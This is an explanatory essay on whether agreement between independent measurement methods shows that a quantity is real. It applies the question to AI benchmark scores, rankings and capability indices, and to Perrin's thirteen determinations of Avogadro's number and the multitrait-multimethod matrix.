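# Agreement between independent measurement methods as evidence that an AI capability is real

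## AI capabilities, benchmarks and what it means for a measured quantity to be real

Multiple determination is the measurement of one quantity by several independent methods. Methods are independent when their errors do not share a source, so that one can be wrong without making the others wrong in the same way. When the methods agree, scientists often conclude that the quantity exists and that the result is not an artifact of one instrument. Many philosophers call this agreement robustness. They usually cite the physicist Jean Perrin, who in the early twentieth century got nearly the same value for Avogadro's number (the number of molecules in a mole of a substance) from very different phenomena.

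People now use the same reasoning to evaluate AI models. When a company reports that its model can write software or do research mathematics, others ask whether a different test would give the same result. How much agreement would prove depends on what the tests measure, how researchers compare their results, and what it means to call a capability "real".

### Scores and capabilities

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that evaluators use to compare AI models. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) treat the tasks and the rule as stand-ins for what they call the phenomenon. In the benchmark GSM8K, the tasks are grade-school word problems, the rule is an exact match with the right answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The phenomenon is usually a capability, meaning what a model is able to do rather than its score on any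 one benchmark, but evaluators see only the score. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that, among the articles that defined their phenomenon, nearly half used a contested definition. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The meaning of "capability" is also unsettled, and the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) devote *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* to it.

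A benchmark score can understate or overstate a model's capability, and the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had both problems. It consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. In 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark), engineers found faults in the tests or the problem description that made the problem extremely difficult or impossible. These faults lower scores, but leaked answers also raise them. Every frontier model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix, or verbatim details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The best score at the time was 80.9%, and it is impossible to tell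 from that number alone how much of it reflects skill.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro to developers as a replacement benchmark, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken too. Frontier models had passed 80.3% of the public tasks, more than the roughly 70% estimated to be sound, so some of their passes must have been on broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

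A benchmark with sound tasks and no leaks can still be too narrow. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles large numbers. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models with strong results on established language benchmarks had notable difficulty with tasks in invented languages. It attributes this at least partly to the older benchmarks not requiring the ability they claim to measure.

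Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that many separate mathematics benchmarks should together give a better estimate of mathematical ability than any one of them, by the law of large numbers. Averaging tends to cancel errors that differ from benchmark to benchmark, but it does not remove a systematic error, which repeats in the same direction and does not shrink with more data. For example, if the answers to every mathematics benchmark had leaked, the average would be as inflated as the individual scores.

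AI evaluators often compute a single measurement from a task suite rather than from one benchmark. A task suite is a collection of tasks, often from several benchmarks. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and runs it as an agent. The choice of scaffold affects the result. *Messier* (2026), a corpus of agent evaluations, has results for the same model on the same benchmark under different scaffolds, and its analysis of model ability keeps only the scaffold that did best. Two evaluators who test the same model with different scaffolds may therefore disagree even if neither made a mistake.

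### Comparing two rankings

The simplest way to compare two benchmarks is to ask whether they put the models in the same order. A rank correlation is a number from -1 to 1 for how closely two rankings match, with 1 for identical orders and -1 for exactly reversed ones. Suppose one benchmark ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them A, B, D, C, E. For Spearman's rho, write down how many places each model moved (0, 0, 1, 1, 0), square the moves and add them up. The sum $S$ is 2. With $n$ models,

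$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6S}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{12}{120} = 0.9.$$

Kendall's tau instead compares the rankings one pair of models at a time. Five models make ten pairs, and the two rankings agree on the order of every pair except C and D. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which gives (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

*KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, reports the same figures from a real case. People corrected mistakes that the benchmark's judge had made in marking five models, and the new ranking matched the old one with a rho of 0.9 and a tau of 0.8. With only five models, this is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, and five of those (the identical one and the four that swap a pair of neighbours) give a rho of 0.9 or more, so a random ranking would do as well about 4% of the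 time. A single model can also change the result a lot when the list is this short. If E had moved from last place to first while the others kept their order, rho would have fallen to 0 and tau to 0.2.

Rankings on similar tasks can differ much more than this. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares the official rankings of eight submissions that appear on both GSO and SWE-fficiency, two benchmarks for making code run faster. The rankings disagree on 9 of the 28 pairs (a tau of about 0.36), and one submission moves five places. Differences in the scoring rule explain only part of the mismatch.

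### From many scores to one number

Evaluators with dozens of benchmarks usually want a shorter summary than dozens of rankings. They can get one from latent factors, which are unobserved variables that researchers infer from correlations among scores. Kearns gives the basic equation as $x = Lf + e$, where $x$ is the list of a model's scores, $f$ is a shorter list of the model's values on the hidden factors, $L$ is a table of how strongly each score depends on each factor, and $e$ is error. If two mathematics benchmarks both depend on mathematical ability, models that do well on one should do well on the other. Kearns adds that the mathematics scores should correlate more closely with each other than with scores on other subjects, such as history trivia. If all the scores correlate equally, the data support a general ability to do well on benchmarks, but not a separate mathematical ability.

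An item response model gives each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty, and predicts success from the difference. The usual formula is logistic:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

where $C$ is the model's ability, $D$ the task's difficulty, and $\alpha$ a slope that sets how quickly the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. With a slope of 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, a model one unit above it 73% of the time, and a model three units above it 95% of the time. *Messier* uses the plainest version, in which every task has a slope of 1. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the formula to whole benchmarks, each with its own difficulty and slope, and fit it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains a regularly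 updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models on a single capability scale.

The formula also shows why old benchmarks stop being useful. A model five units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 99.3% and a model six units above it scores 99.8%, and a few faulty questions would hide that gap. A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all its tasks, so it no longer separates them. Saturation also depends on the scoring rule. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the top five models answered 96% to 98% of simple questions correctly on single attempts. When credit required success across repeated attempts and close variants of each question, the same five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%.

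The fit does not determine the unit or the zero point of the scale, so researchers have to choose them. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does adding ten to every ability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI scales the ECI so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, and it warns that a value is meaningless on its own, though differences between models are meaningful. Ho and colleagues concede that no single number captures what a model can do. In their data, Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images.

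A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which evaluators predict the model will succeed half the time. The evaluation organisation METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures, using human completion time as the measure of difficulty, and takes the point where the curve crosses 50%. The doubling time is how long the best models' time horizon takes to double. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task in much less than two hours. Success rates also vary widely among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another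 third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its present suite, which has too few tasks hard enough to separate the strongest models.

### Three claims in the word "real"

Calling a capability real can mean that the result is not an artefact of one test, that one cause produces many results, or that there is a quantity with a stable unit. Each claim requires a different strength of agreement between measurement methods. Methods agree in order if they rank the models the same way, in rate if they give the same speed of change, and in value if they give the same number in the same unit. Invented time horizons for three successive models, released six months apart, show the difference.

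| Task suite | First model | Second model | Third model | Agrees with suite 1 in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suite 1 | 10 min | 20 min | 40 min | |
| Suite 2 | 10 min | 12 min | 14 min | order |
| Suite 3 | 1 min | 2 min | 4 min | order and rate |
| Suite 4 | 10 min | 21 min | 39 min | order, rate and, nearly, value |

Agreement in order is often enough to show that a result is not an artefact of one test. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, describes measurement as a mapping from a relation among things, such as "is at least as capable as", to a relation among numbers. A ranking needs to preserve only the order, so stretching the scale does not affect it. *Messier*, for instance, orders 74 models much as the ECI does, with a rho of 0.84, but both orders come from item response models fitted to benchmark results, so the two methods are not fully independent.

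Agreement on how models rank is weak evidence for anything beyond the ranking, because an error that affects all models alike leaves their order unchanged. When *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter (2026), announced corrections to errors in 42% of the problems in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, it reported that scores rose across the board but rankings stayed similar. *BenchMarker* (2026) found that removing contaminated questions (ones the models may have seen in training) from twelve multiple-choice benchmarks did not change the ranking of ten models. Removing badly written questions moved some models by up to two places.

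*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) describes a demanding version of the claim that one cause lies behind many results. In this version, which comes from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, the thing measured must exist, and changes in it must cause the changes in the scores. Freiesleben thinks this is hard to defend for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, and because research into models' internal workings has mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. Freiesleben prefers to define a capability by its relations to other capabilities and to tasks, which leaves open whether the capability exists.

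Agreement in rate bears on Borsboom's second condition. If a single cause drives results on two suites, both should move as it grows, and on comparable scales they should move at the same speed. A shared ranking cannot show that they do, as suites 1 and 2 in the table illustrate. Comparing rates, however, requires the distances between scores to be meaningful. Doubling times are convenient because they do not depend on the unit. If every human time estimate were three times too long, the doubling time would be the same. Even when rates agree, two separate causes can be growing at the same rate, for example when developers raise spending on coding and mathematics together. The common cause might also be something other than a capability, such as model size. Kearns found that factors extracted from benchmark scores tend to reduce to proxies for it.

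Independent measurements of a quantity with a stable unit have to agree in value, as Perrin's estimates of Avogadro's number did. Each of his methods could have been off by a factor of ten. A constant error like that would not change a ranking or a doubling time, but it would have ruined the agreement. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) cannot pass or fail this test as it stands, because its unit is a convention set by the scores assigned to two models. A second index tied to the same two models would match the ECI at those points whatever either index measured. Time horizons are a better candidate, since an hour of human work has a meaning outside any one test suite. METR has measured horizons in domains besides software and found similar exponential trends but different absolute lengths, so the results agree in rate but not in value. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable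 tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a "two-hour horizon" is not very informative unless the tasks are specified.

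## Perrin's thirteen determinations of Avogadro's number

Around 1900 chemists knew the relative weights of atoms but disagreed about whether atoms existed. Elements combine in fixed proportions by mass, which makes sense if each element consists of identical particles. Sceptics such as the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald accepted the proportions but treated the particles as an aid to reasoning. Perrin explained in his Nobel lecture, *Discontinuous Structure of Matter* (1926), that chemistry alone could not settle the question. Its laws and formulas depend only on ratios, so they would stay the same if every atom became a thousand times smaller, or shrank without limit until matter was continuous. To show that atoms existed, somebody had to find their absolute weight.

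Avogadro's number, N, is the number of molecules in a mole. In 1811 Amedeo Avogadro proposed that equal volumes of any two gases, at the same temperature and pressure, contain the same number of molecules. Perrin (1910), in *Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality*, defined a mole (then called a gram-molecule) as the mass of a substance that, as a gas, fills the same volume as 2 grams of hydrogen. A mole of water weighs 18 grams, so one molecule weighs 18/N grams. Since 2019 the international system of units has fixed N at exactly 6.02214076 × 10²³. Perrin usually wrote his values as multiples of 10²², and in that form today's value is 60.2 × 10²².

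Physicists already had estimates from the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a collection of colliding molecules. A gas's viscosity indicates how far a molecule travels between collisions, and that distance gives the total surface area of the molecules. The volume of the condensed substance roughly gives their total volume. If N spheres of diameter D have total surface $A = \pi N D^2$ and total volume $V = \pi N D^3/6$, then $D = 6V/A$, and N follows. The estimates ranged from 40 to 120 × 10²² depending on the gas, and Perrin did not think they could convince anyone who doubted that molecules exist, since the theory assumed molecules from the start. According to Coko, in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, Perrin had seen as early as 1901 that similar values from phenomena unrelated to gases would help.

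### Counting grains at different heights

Perrin himself estimated Avogadro's number from Brownian movement, the constant, irregular motion of microscopic grains in a liquid, which the botanist Robert Brown described in 1827. By the end of the century the physicist Léon Gouy had ruled out the obvious external causes. The grains moved just as much at night in the countryside as beside a busy street, and dimming the light a thousandfold made no difference. Neighbouring grains also moved independently, whereas a current would have carried them along together. Perrin supposed that molecules of the liquid were knocking the grains about, and that a grain would therefore behave like a very large molecule. Air falls to half its sea-level density at an altitude of about 6 kilometres. A suspension of equal grains should thin in the same way, but over a much shorter height, because the grains are so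 much heavier than air molecules.

Consider a thin horizontal slice of the liquid, of thickness $dh$, with $n$ grains per unit volume. If the gas laws apply to grains, they exert a pressure $nRT/N$, where $R$ is the gas constant and $T$ the absolute temperature. The slice stays where it is, so the pressure below must exceed the pressure above by just enough to carry the grains' weight:

$$\frac{RT}{N}\,dn = -n\,m'g\,dh.$$

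Here $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $m'$ is the grain's mass minus the mass of liquid it displaces. Integrating gives

$$n(h) = n(0)\,e^{-N m' g h/RT}.$$

Perrin could measure everything in this formula except N. For grains he used gamboge, a yellow plant resin that forms tiny spheres in water. Sorting the spheres by size in a centrifuge took months, and a kilogram of resin yielded a few tenths of a gram of grains of nearly equal size. In *Atoms*, Perrin (1916) reports that he measured their density in three ways and got 1.1942, 1.194 and 1.195 grams per cubic centimetre. He also found their radius in three ways, by measuring rows of grains lying side by side, counting the grains in a known mass of resin, and timing how fast a cloud of them sank.

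To count the grains, Perrin covered the microscope's eyepiece with foil pierced with a needle, so that he saw no more than five or six grains at a time and could count them at a glance. In his most careful series he counted 13,000 grains at four levels, each 30 micrometres above the last. The concentrations were in the proportions 100, 47, 22.6 and 12. A perfect exponential would have given 100, 48, 23 and 11.1.

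Perrin gives enough data to repeat the calculation. The grains had a radius of 0.212 micrometres and were 0.2067 grams per cubic centimetre denser than the water, so $m'$ was about 8.25 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. At 20 °C, $RT$ is about 2,437 joules per mole. Between the lowest and highest levels, 90 micrometres apart, the concentration fell from 100 to 12, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 2.12. Therefore

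$$N = \frac{RT \ln(n_0/n)}{m' g h} = \frac{2437 \times 2.12}{(8.25 \times 10^{-18})(9.81)(9.0 \times 10^{-5})} \approx 7.1 \times 10^{23}.$$

Perrin's own figure was 70.5 × 10²², which is 17% too high. The calculation is very sensitive to the size of the grains, because their mass depends on the cube of the radius. A true radius of 0.224 micrometres, less than 6% larger than the measured one, would explain the whole error.

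### Measuring how far grains wander

Albert Einstein had worked out in 1905 how far a grain should drift. Earlier experimenters had tried to measure the grains' speed and got nowhere. A grain changes direction far too often for anyone to follow its path, and the energies they computed were about 100,000 times too small, according to Mayo (1996), in *The Experimental Basis from Which to Test Hypotheses*. Einstein's formula needs only the straight-line distance between a grain's positions at two moments. The grain is as likely to move left as right, so its average displacement is zero, but the average of the *squared* displacement grows in proportion to the time $t$:

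$$\langle x^2 \rangle = \frac{RTt}{3\pi\eta a N}$$

where $\eta$ is the viscosity of the liquid and $a$ the radius of the grain. The ratio $RT/N$ sets how hard the molecules knock the grain about, and $\eta$ and $a$ set how much the liquid resists. For the gamboge grains above, in water at 20 °C, today's value of N gives a typical sideways drift of 7.8 micrometres in 30 seconds, and only twice that in two minutes.

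Coko describes three early tests of Einstein's formula, by The Svedberg in Sweden, Max Seddig in Germany and Victor Henri in France, none of which confirmed it. Henri filmed the grains and concluded in 1908 that the formula did not apply to them. This fit the view of French physicists who suspected that electric forces also drove the motion. Perrin, already sure of his height experiments, thought Einstein had made an unjustified assumption. He tried the formula anyway, with grains whose radius he knew accurately. In 1909 he announced a value of 70.5 × 10²², the same as his height experiments gave, based on about 3,000 displacements.

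This agreement is a little suspicious, because the two methods agreed far better with each other than with the true value. Both figures were 17% too high. Perrin had used the same kind of grains for both, and he and his students knew what value to expect. An error in the grains' radius would push both results in the same direction, but it cannot explain the match by itself. The height formula contains the cube of the radius and the displacement formula contains only the radius, so the 6% error that would account for the excess in the height result would account for only about a third of the excess in the displacement result.

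Perrin also tested whether the motion was random in the way that the formula requires. He recorded 500 displacements and shifted them all to a common starting point. If the motion was random, a predictable number of end points should fall in each concentric ring around that point. Mayo reprints the counts for nine rings, and none is more than five away from the prediction. The third ring has 106 against an expected 107, and the eighth has 17 against 14. The chi-square measure of misfit is about 2 for these counts, where random scatter alone would produce 7 or 8 on average. A current or vibration pushing the grains should have made the pattern lopsided.

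### The thirteen values

Perrin closed *Atoms*, which first appeared in French in 1913, with a table of thirteen values. The last column here compares each with today's.

| Phenomenon | N (× 10²²) | Difference from 60.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 62 | +3% |
| Brownian movement: distribution by height | 68.3 | +13% |
| Brownian movement: displacement | 68.8 | +14% |
| Brownian movement: rotation | 65 | +8% |
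| Brownian movement: diffusion | 69 | +15% |
| Critical opalescence | 75 | +25% |
| Blue of the sky | 60 (?) | 0% |
| Black-body spectrum | 64 | +6% |
| Charged spheres in a gas | 68 | +13% |
| Radioactivity: electric charge | 62.5 | +4% |
| Radioactivity: helium produced | 64 | +6% |
| Radioactivity: radium lost | 71 | +18% |
| Radioactivity: energy released | 60 | 0% |

Critical opalescence is the milkiness of a fluid close to the temperature at which liquid and vapour become indistinguishable. Small random variations in density cause both this milkiness and the blue of a clear sky. The black-body spectrum is the mix of colours that a hot enclosure gives off. The question mark is Perrin's.

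The largest value is only 25% above the smallest. Coko reports that Perrin thought the height experiment could in principle have given any value from zero to infinity. Estimates from gases had by then narrowed the plausible range to a factor of about three, but a spread of 25% across such different phenomena is still hard to attribute to chance.

The table is less impressive as a measurement of N. Eleven of the thirteen values are too high, and the other two are low by less than 1%. If each error had been equally likely to be high or low, independently of the others, eleven or more high values would have occurred about 1% of the time. The average is 66.0. Treating the thirteen errors as independent gives that average an uncertainty of about 1.2, but the true value is more than four times that far away. So some of the errors were probably correlated, and it is not hard to find places where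 the methods overlapped.

All four Brownian rows depend on the grain's radius and on the assumption that a grain has the same average kinetic energy as a molecule. All but the height method also use a formula for the drag on a small sphere, as does the work with charged spheres, the kind of experiment for which Robert Millikan became famous.

The four radioactive rows depend on counting alpha particles, the helium atoms that radium shoots out. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger measured 34 billion a second from each gram of radium. Dividing the total electric charge by the count gives the charge on one particle, which can be used to calculate N. N can also be calculated by combining the count with the volume of helium that collects in a year, the fraction of the radium that disappears each second (about one part in 10¹¹), or the heat that the radium gives off. In each calculation N is proportional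 to the count, so a count 10% too high would have raised all four answers by 10%. Marie Curie and André Debierne repeated the helium measurement with polonium and got 65 × 10²², but they used the same counting techniques.

Perrin also had to choose which gas's value to put in his table. He got about 40 × 10²² from the viscosity of oxygen, 45 × 10²² from nitrogen, 50 × 10²² from carbon monoxide and 62 × 10²² from argon. He used argon because the calculation treats molecules as spheres and an argon molecule is a single atom. That is a good reason, but he put the probable error at roughly 30%, and the values in the table would have agreed much less closely if he had used a less suitable gas.

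It is therefore fairer to count the thirteen methods as six families: gas viscosity, Brownian movement, scattered light, black-body radiation, charged spheres and radioactivity. Their results still agree, even though the families have no instrument in common and the theory of heat radiation does not depend on the size of resin grains. All six rest on the assumption that matter comes in countable units, which was the point in dispute.

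### What the agreement proved

Perrin concluded that the existence of molecules had "a probability bordering on certainty". He also explained how a sceptic could avoid that conclusion. N appears in thirteen equations, so the sceptic could eliminate it and accept the twelve equations that remain, which relate only observable things and don't mention molecules. One of them predicts how fast spheres a micrometre wide will spread through water, given the brightness of the yellow light from a furnace of molten iron. Perrin thought it would be a mistake to leave molecules out, because nobody would have found the equations without the idea of them.

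The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued in 1984 that agreement between measurements on things as different as a furnace and a drop of water needs an explanation. If there were no molecules, the experiments would have nothing to do with one another and their agreement would be "an utterly astonishing coincidence". Salmon's explanation was that molecules are the common cause of the results. Nancy Cartwright had made a related argument a year earlier, which she called an inference to the most probable cause. Mayo quotes both. In Cartwright's version, any one of the thirteen phenomena would be enough to infer that atoms exist if we were sure enough how atoms produced it. We usually are not, so a single result might be an artefact of the experiment, but it would be odd for thirteen artefacts to give the same number.

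Ian Hacking also connected Perrin with the argument from coincidence. Hacking is better known for a different test of reality, that we should believe in the things we can manipulate ("if you can spray them, then they are real"). But as Chen and Hricko point out in *Experimental criteria for accessing reality*, Perrin did not manipulate atoms and molecules, so on Hacking's approach the case for their reality has to rest on the argument from coincidence.

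Salmon and Cartwright reason from the finished table. Mayo objects that Perrin's experiments succeeded before the table existed and did not depend on it. Perrin had to know that the grains were equal and their motion random before he could get a trustworthy N, and he checked this within each experiment, for example with the ring test. Mayo agrees that Perrin argued from coincidence, but mostly on a smaller scale, as when three measurements of density gave the same answer. Peter Achinstein, in Chen and Hricko's summary, combines the two ideas by saying that Perrin first eliminated other causes of Brownian movement, such as traffic and convection, and then argued that the existence of molecules made his results very probable.

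Mayo is right about the order of events, and the checks explain why Perrin's numbers deserved to be taken seriously when Henri's did not settle the matter. The rings show that the grains move at random, but not that Einstein's formula has the correct numerical factor. An error in that factor would have affected every displacement measurement equally, however uniform the grains, and only a value of N obtained without the formula could have exposed it.

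Robert Hudson doubts that Perrin's case rested on agreement between methods at all. In Hudson's reading, as Chen and Hricko describe it, Perrin trusted one method, the height distribution, and used it to calibrate the others. Perrin's own words are good evidence for this. He said that the height method allowed unlimited precision, and that he tested Einstein's formulas by seeing whether they gave "the value already found". When other people's tests of Einstein failed, he suspected the formula rather than his own result.

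The origin of that trust is a problem for Hudson. Coko examines Perrin's 1908 papers, which most of the philosophers did not use, and finds that the height experiment began as a comparison. Perrin computed the pressure exerted by his grains and compared it with the pressure that the kinetic theory gave for the same number of gas molecules. The two were nearly equal, which he took as support for both the result and the shaky assumptions behind it, including the extension of the gas laws to visible grains. So the height experiment itself needed an agreement before it could serve as a standard. It was also not very accurate. Max Planck's value from black-body radiation, 61 × 10²², was within 2% of the true value, and adjusting it to match Perrin's 70.5 × 10²² would have made it less accurate.

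Coko's chronology also strengthens the coincidence argument in a way that the finished table cannot. By the end of 1908, Perrin could compare his result with these:

- the kinetic theory of gases, at about 70 × 10²²
- measurements of the electron's charge at Cambridge, which put N between 43 and 96 × 10²²
- black-body radiation, with 61 from Planck and 77 from Hendrik Lorentz
- Rutherford's work on radioactivity, which put N between 62 and 77 × 10²²

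Perrin said he was lucky that most of the experimenters had worked at the same time without knowing each other's results, so nobody could have adjusted a value to fit. Their results are better evidence than his later displacement value, even though they are more scattered. Coko's reading of the history has the most support. Perrin deliberately argued from agreement from the beginning, and the argument was strong because the agreement was numerical, the methods rested on different theories, and he explained the discordant results when they appeared. Salmon and Cartwright describe the logic correctly but leave out most of what made it convincing.

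Bas van Fraassen rejects this argument. According to Coko, he holds that Perrin neither tried to establish the existence of molecules nor did so. On this view, Perrin gave N, one of the kinetic theory's most important parameters, an "empirical grounding" by connecting it to measurable quantities. The claim about Perrin's intentions is hard to reconcile with his writings. In his first paper on the height experiments, he set out to prove that molecular agitation caused Brownian movement, and the conclusion of *Atoms* is about the real existence of molecules. The claim that he didn't establish their existence is harder to refute. Somebody who accepts the twelve equations without believing in molecules will make all the same predictions as Perrin. Whether that person is missing something depends on whether a coincidence on this scale needs an explanation, which no measurement will decide.

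Alan Chalmers replied to van Fraassen in 2011. In Chen and Hricko's account, Chalmers recommends splitting the atomic theory into separate claims and asking which ones the evidence tested. He thinks Perrin made a stronger case for atoms than anyone before him, and that the kinetic theory, though strictly false, was roughly right in many of its claims. His reason is that so much varied evidence would be unlikely to fit a badly wrong theory.

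Chen and Hricko think Perrin established less than that. If experimenters can determine how many of something there are in a given amount of a substance, they have good reason to believe it comes in separate units. Perrin's work meets this criterion, so it supports belief in unobservable, discrete particles, and it confirms Avogadro's hypothesis that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of them. It does not support everything people believed about atoms. In *Atoms*, Perrin also described the atoms of an element as indivisible and absolutely identical. Both claims are false (isotopes of the same element have different masses), but the thirteen concordant values of N did not reveal this because none of the experiments tested either claim.

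They go further and argue that Perrin's results could not confirm the kinetic theory or Einstein's model either, since he used both to calculate N. This would be right if he had used only one method, but with several, a badly wrong tool produces a value that disagrees with the others. If Einstein's formula had been off by a factor of two, the displacement value of N would have been about double or half the others. Physicists took Henri's failure seriously for this reason. The agreement therefore tested the formula, but only to within the 10% or 20% by which the values differed.

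## When agreement between methods counts as evidence

Philosophers have tried to state the argument from agreement without relying on Perrin's case. The best-known version is in Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981). We find the edges of a table in roughly the same place by sight and by touch. Wimsatt thinks this is ultimately why we take the table to be real, since very few illusions could fool several senses in the same way. Eronen similarly argues in *Robustness and reality* that we are justified in believing in the things scientists study insofar as we have robust evidence for them.

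In Wimsatt's procedure, an investigator studies something through several independent processes and looks for results that stay the same. The investigator then works out how far the processes can vary before the results change, and explains any failures to agree. Several methods should be better than one because they are less likely to all mislead us. If each method has a probability $p$ of misleading us, and the methods fail independently, then all $m$ of them mislead us with probability $p^m$. Three methods that each fail 10% of the time all fail only 0.1% of the time. A single chain of reasoning gets worse as it gets longer, because one bad step is enough to ruin it, so three steps with the same 10% failure rate go wrong 27% of the time.

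The calculation is valid only if the methods fail independently, and Wimsatt describes a case where a whole field wrongly assumed that they did. Group selection is natural selection that acts on groups of organisms rather than on individuals. In 1978 the biologist Michael Wade reviewed twelve mathematical models of it, and almost all predicted that it would rarely matter in nature. The models came from different biologists, some sympathetic to group selection, and most of their simplifying assumptions differed. But in Wade's experiments with flour beetles, group selection was strong enough to overcome individual selection in the opposite direction.

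Wade reexamined the models and found five unrealistic assumptions that many of them shared, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model contained at least three of these assumptions, and five models contained them all. One assumption was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce, which left out the more important difference. Wimsatt doubts that this was chance. He thinks the biologists had all learned to treat a group as just a collection of individuals, so the assumptions seemed harmless to both supporters and sceptics.

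IQ tests have a related weakness. Designers chose questions for newer tests partly by whether the results agreed with older tests, so agreement between old and new tests is unsurprising.

### Hunger, thirst and two machines

Two tests can also agree because both measure the same wrong thing. The psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed a check for this problem in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. In their check, researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and put all the correlations in one table. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same trait, and discriminant validity if it does not agree too closely with measures of different traits.

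One of their examples uses data from a 1937 study of animal drives. An obstruction box tests how willing an animal is to cross an unpleasant barrier to get what it wants, and an activity wheel records how much it runs. The numbers below are correlations across animals, and those in brackets come from repeating the same measurement.

| | Hunger, box | Thirst, box | Hunger, wheel | Thirst, wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
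| Hunger, box | (0.58) | | | |
| Thirst, box | 0.54 | (not reported) | | |
| Hunger, wheel | **0.48** | 0.31 | (0.83) | |
| Thirst, wheel | 0.35 | **0.33** | 0.87 | (0.92) |

The bold figures compare the same drive on two machines. Both are clearly above zero, as they should be. But there is no sign that the two machines both measure thirst in particular, because thirst in the box correlates almost as well with *hunger* on the wheel (0.31) as with thirst on the wheel (0.33), and hunger in the box correlates slightly better with thirst on the wheel (0.35). An experimenter who had measured only thirst would have seen just the 0.33 and might have concluded that both machines measure thirst, if not very well. Hunger does better, because its correlation across the two machines (0.48) is higher than both 0.31 and 0.35.

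Campbell and Fiske also want two measures of one trait to correlate better than measures of different traits that happen to use the same method. Neither drive passes. On the wheel, hunger and thirst correlate at 0.87, which is about as well as each correlates with itself on a second measurement. The wheel seems to have ranked the animals mostly by something else, perhaps by how much they like running. (The fourth requirement is that the traits should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever method is used, and checking this takes at least three traits.)

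Most of the studies that Campbell and Fiske examined did poorly by their criteria. In one, researchers interviewed people about their fathers and their bosses, and the two attitudes correlated at 0.64. Most of that correlation probably came from the interview itself, though on its own it would have looked like good evidence for a general attitude to authority. The researchers had also measured both attitudes with a checklist, and attitude to the father by one method correlated with attitude to the boss by the other at only 0.08 and 0.19. The two measures of attitude to the father agreed to some extent, at 0.40, but the two measures of attitude to the boss correlated at −0.10.

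The table is useful even when the methods are not fully independent, which Campbell and Fiske considered normal. A bias shared by two methods raises all the correlations between them, including those between different traits. The correlations between different traits therefore serve as a baseline that the same-trait correlations must exceed. For AI models, the traits could be mathematics and coding, and the methods could be multiple-choice questions and open-ended tasks. If the two methods' mathematics scores correlate no more strongly than mathematics scores from one method do with coding scores from the other, their agreement is no evidence of a separate mathematical capability. Kearns's comparison of mathematics with history trivia relies on the same idea.

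Psychologists still use the method, though Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, list some long-standing problems with it. Raw correlations mix real differences with measurement error, as the box's poor repeatability illustrates. Statisticians have built models to separate the two, but the model closest to the original idea often fails to produce a usable solution, even on simulated data designed to suit it. It can also be unclear what counts as a trait and what counts as a method. For example, someone testing a model's mathematics would treat skill with software tools as part of the method, while someone testing it as an agent would treat that skill as the trait.

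### How much agreement is worth

Wimsatt's formula gives the chance that every method fails. Usually people want to know how likely it is that the thing is real, given that the methods agree. Bayes's theorem answers this by multiplying the odds we started with by a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid \text{agreement})}{P(\text{not real} \mid \text{agreement})} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{not real})} \times \frac{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{real})}{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{not real})}$$

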